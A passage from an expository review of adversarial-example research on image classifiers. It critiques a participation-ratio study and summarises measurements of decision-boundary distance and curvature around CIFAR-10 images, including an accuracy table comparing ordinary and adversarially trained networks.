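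The threshold of 0.9 causes another difficulty, because multiplying a network's logits by ten brings many more inputs above it without changing any predicted class, and therefore without changing the network's true robust accuracy. The search from noise would then stop sooner, and the ratio would probably rise. Robust networks give most correctly classified test images a probability of only 60–70%, so a typical photograph lies outside their perceptual manifold. Part of the correlation could therefore reflect differences in confidence. The problem is greater for CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. Salvatore and colleagues required a similarity of 0.6 between image and caption, but photographs reach only about 0.3 with a simple caption. The sampled region for "a photo of a bedroom" therefore excludes most photographs of bedrooms, and a meaningless string of letters gave almost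 the same ratio.

The correlation also doesn't show which way causation runs. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that a lower dimension makes a network robust, but robustness could instead lower the ratio. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes, so the search has to alter a noise image more before the network becomes confident. The samples then look less like noise, and the ratio falls. None of the 18 networks had been trained to reduce the ratio. Training networks to do so and then measuring their robust accuracy would be a much better test.

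Some evidence already suggests that keeping confident regions away from noise isn't enough to prevent adversarial examples. Stutz and colleagues' confidence-calibrated CIFAR-10 network accepted none of the altered noise images in their tests, but attackers could still obtain confident wrong answers for 68.4% of photographs. The simple model also doesn't explain why attacks succeed with such small perturbations. According to Salvatore and colleagues, the squared distance in this model between a random image and a full-dimensional ellipsoid is about 50, which makes the distance about 7. An attacker who can change each value by at most 8/255 can move an image by at most 1.74.

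Samples from robust networks are more like natural images in some respects, such as having more of their variation in large-scale patterns. But the main directions in which the samples vary match those of natural images only slightly better than chance, even for the most robust networks. A set of images can therefore have a lower participation ratio and still have little in common with photographs.

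### Boundaries close to the image in many directions

Paiton and colleagues measured the region around photographs, where attacks take place. For each image, they searched for 50 perpendicular directions, starting with the one in which the decision boundary is closest. The table shows the accuracy of two networks when an attacker can use only the first or only the tenth direction.

| $L_2$ length | Ordinary network, first | Ordinary network, tenth | Adversarially trained, first | Adversarially trained, tenth |
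|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |

A perturbation of length 0.25 in the tenth direction harms the ordinary network almost as much as one in the first. Adversarial training moves the boundary several times further away. The search can miss closer directions, so the true distances may be shorter.

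Paiton and colleagues also measured the boundary's principal curvatures, which describe how sharply it bends in each direction at a given point. They are all zero for a flat boundary and all $1/R$, apart from the sign, for a sphere of radius $R$. Curvature was higher at the boundary between a photograph and its adversarial examples than at the boundary between two photographs, and higher within the directions found by the search than in random ones. Adversarial training flattened the boundary, particularly near the images. The training method affected both distance and curvature much more than the architecture did.

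These results support Goodfellow and colleagues' idea of large, continuous regions of errors, but they rule out entirely flat boundaries. If an image's nearest boundary were flat, an exact search would first find the direction perpendicular to it, and all later directions would run parallel to that boundary and never cross it. CIFAR-10 has nine incorrect classes for each image, so flat boundaries could account for at most nine directions, but the search found 50. A single tilted plane, as in the simplest version of boundary tilting, therefore cannot explain these results. The distance to the boundary also changed smoothly between the directions, which is evidence against a 2019 proposal that adversarial examples come from sharp protrusions of the boundary.

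The dimpled manifold model correctly predicts a curved boundary that stays close to the data. But its usual illustration shows only one direction off the image manifold, while in these networks the boundary is close in dozens of independent directions. This fits Salvatore and colleagues' broader claim that misclassified points lie near an image in many directions, although 50 directions are a small fraction of the 3,072 in the input space. Random noise of the same size as these perturbations seldom changes the classification, so the wrong classes can't fill most of the space immediately around a photograph.
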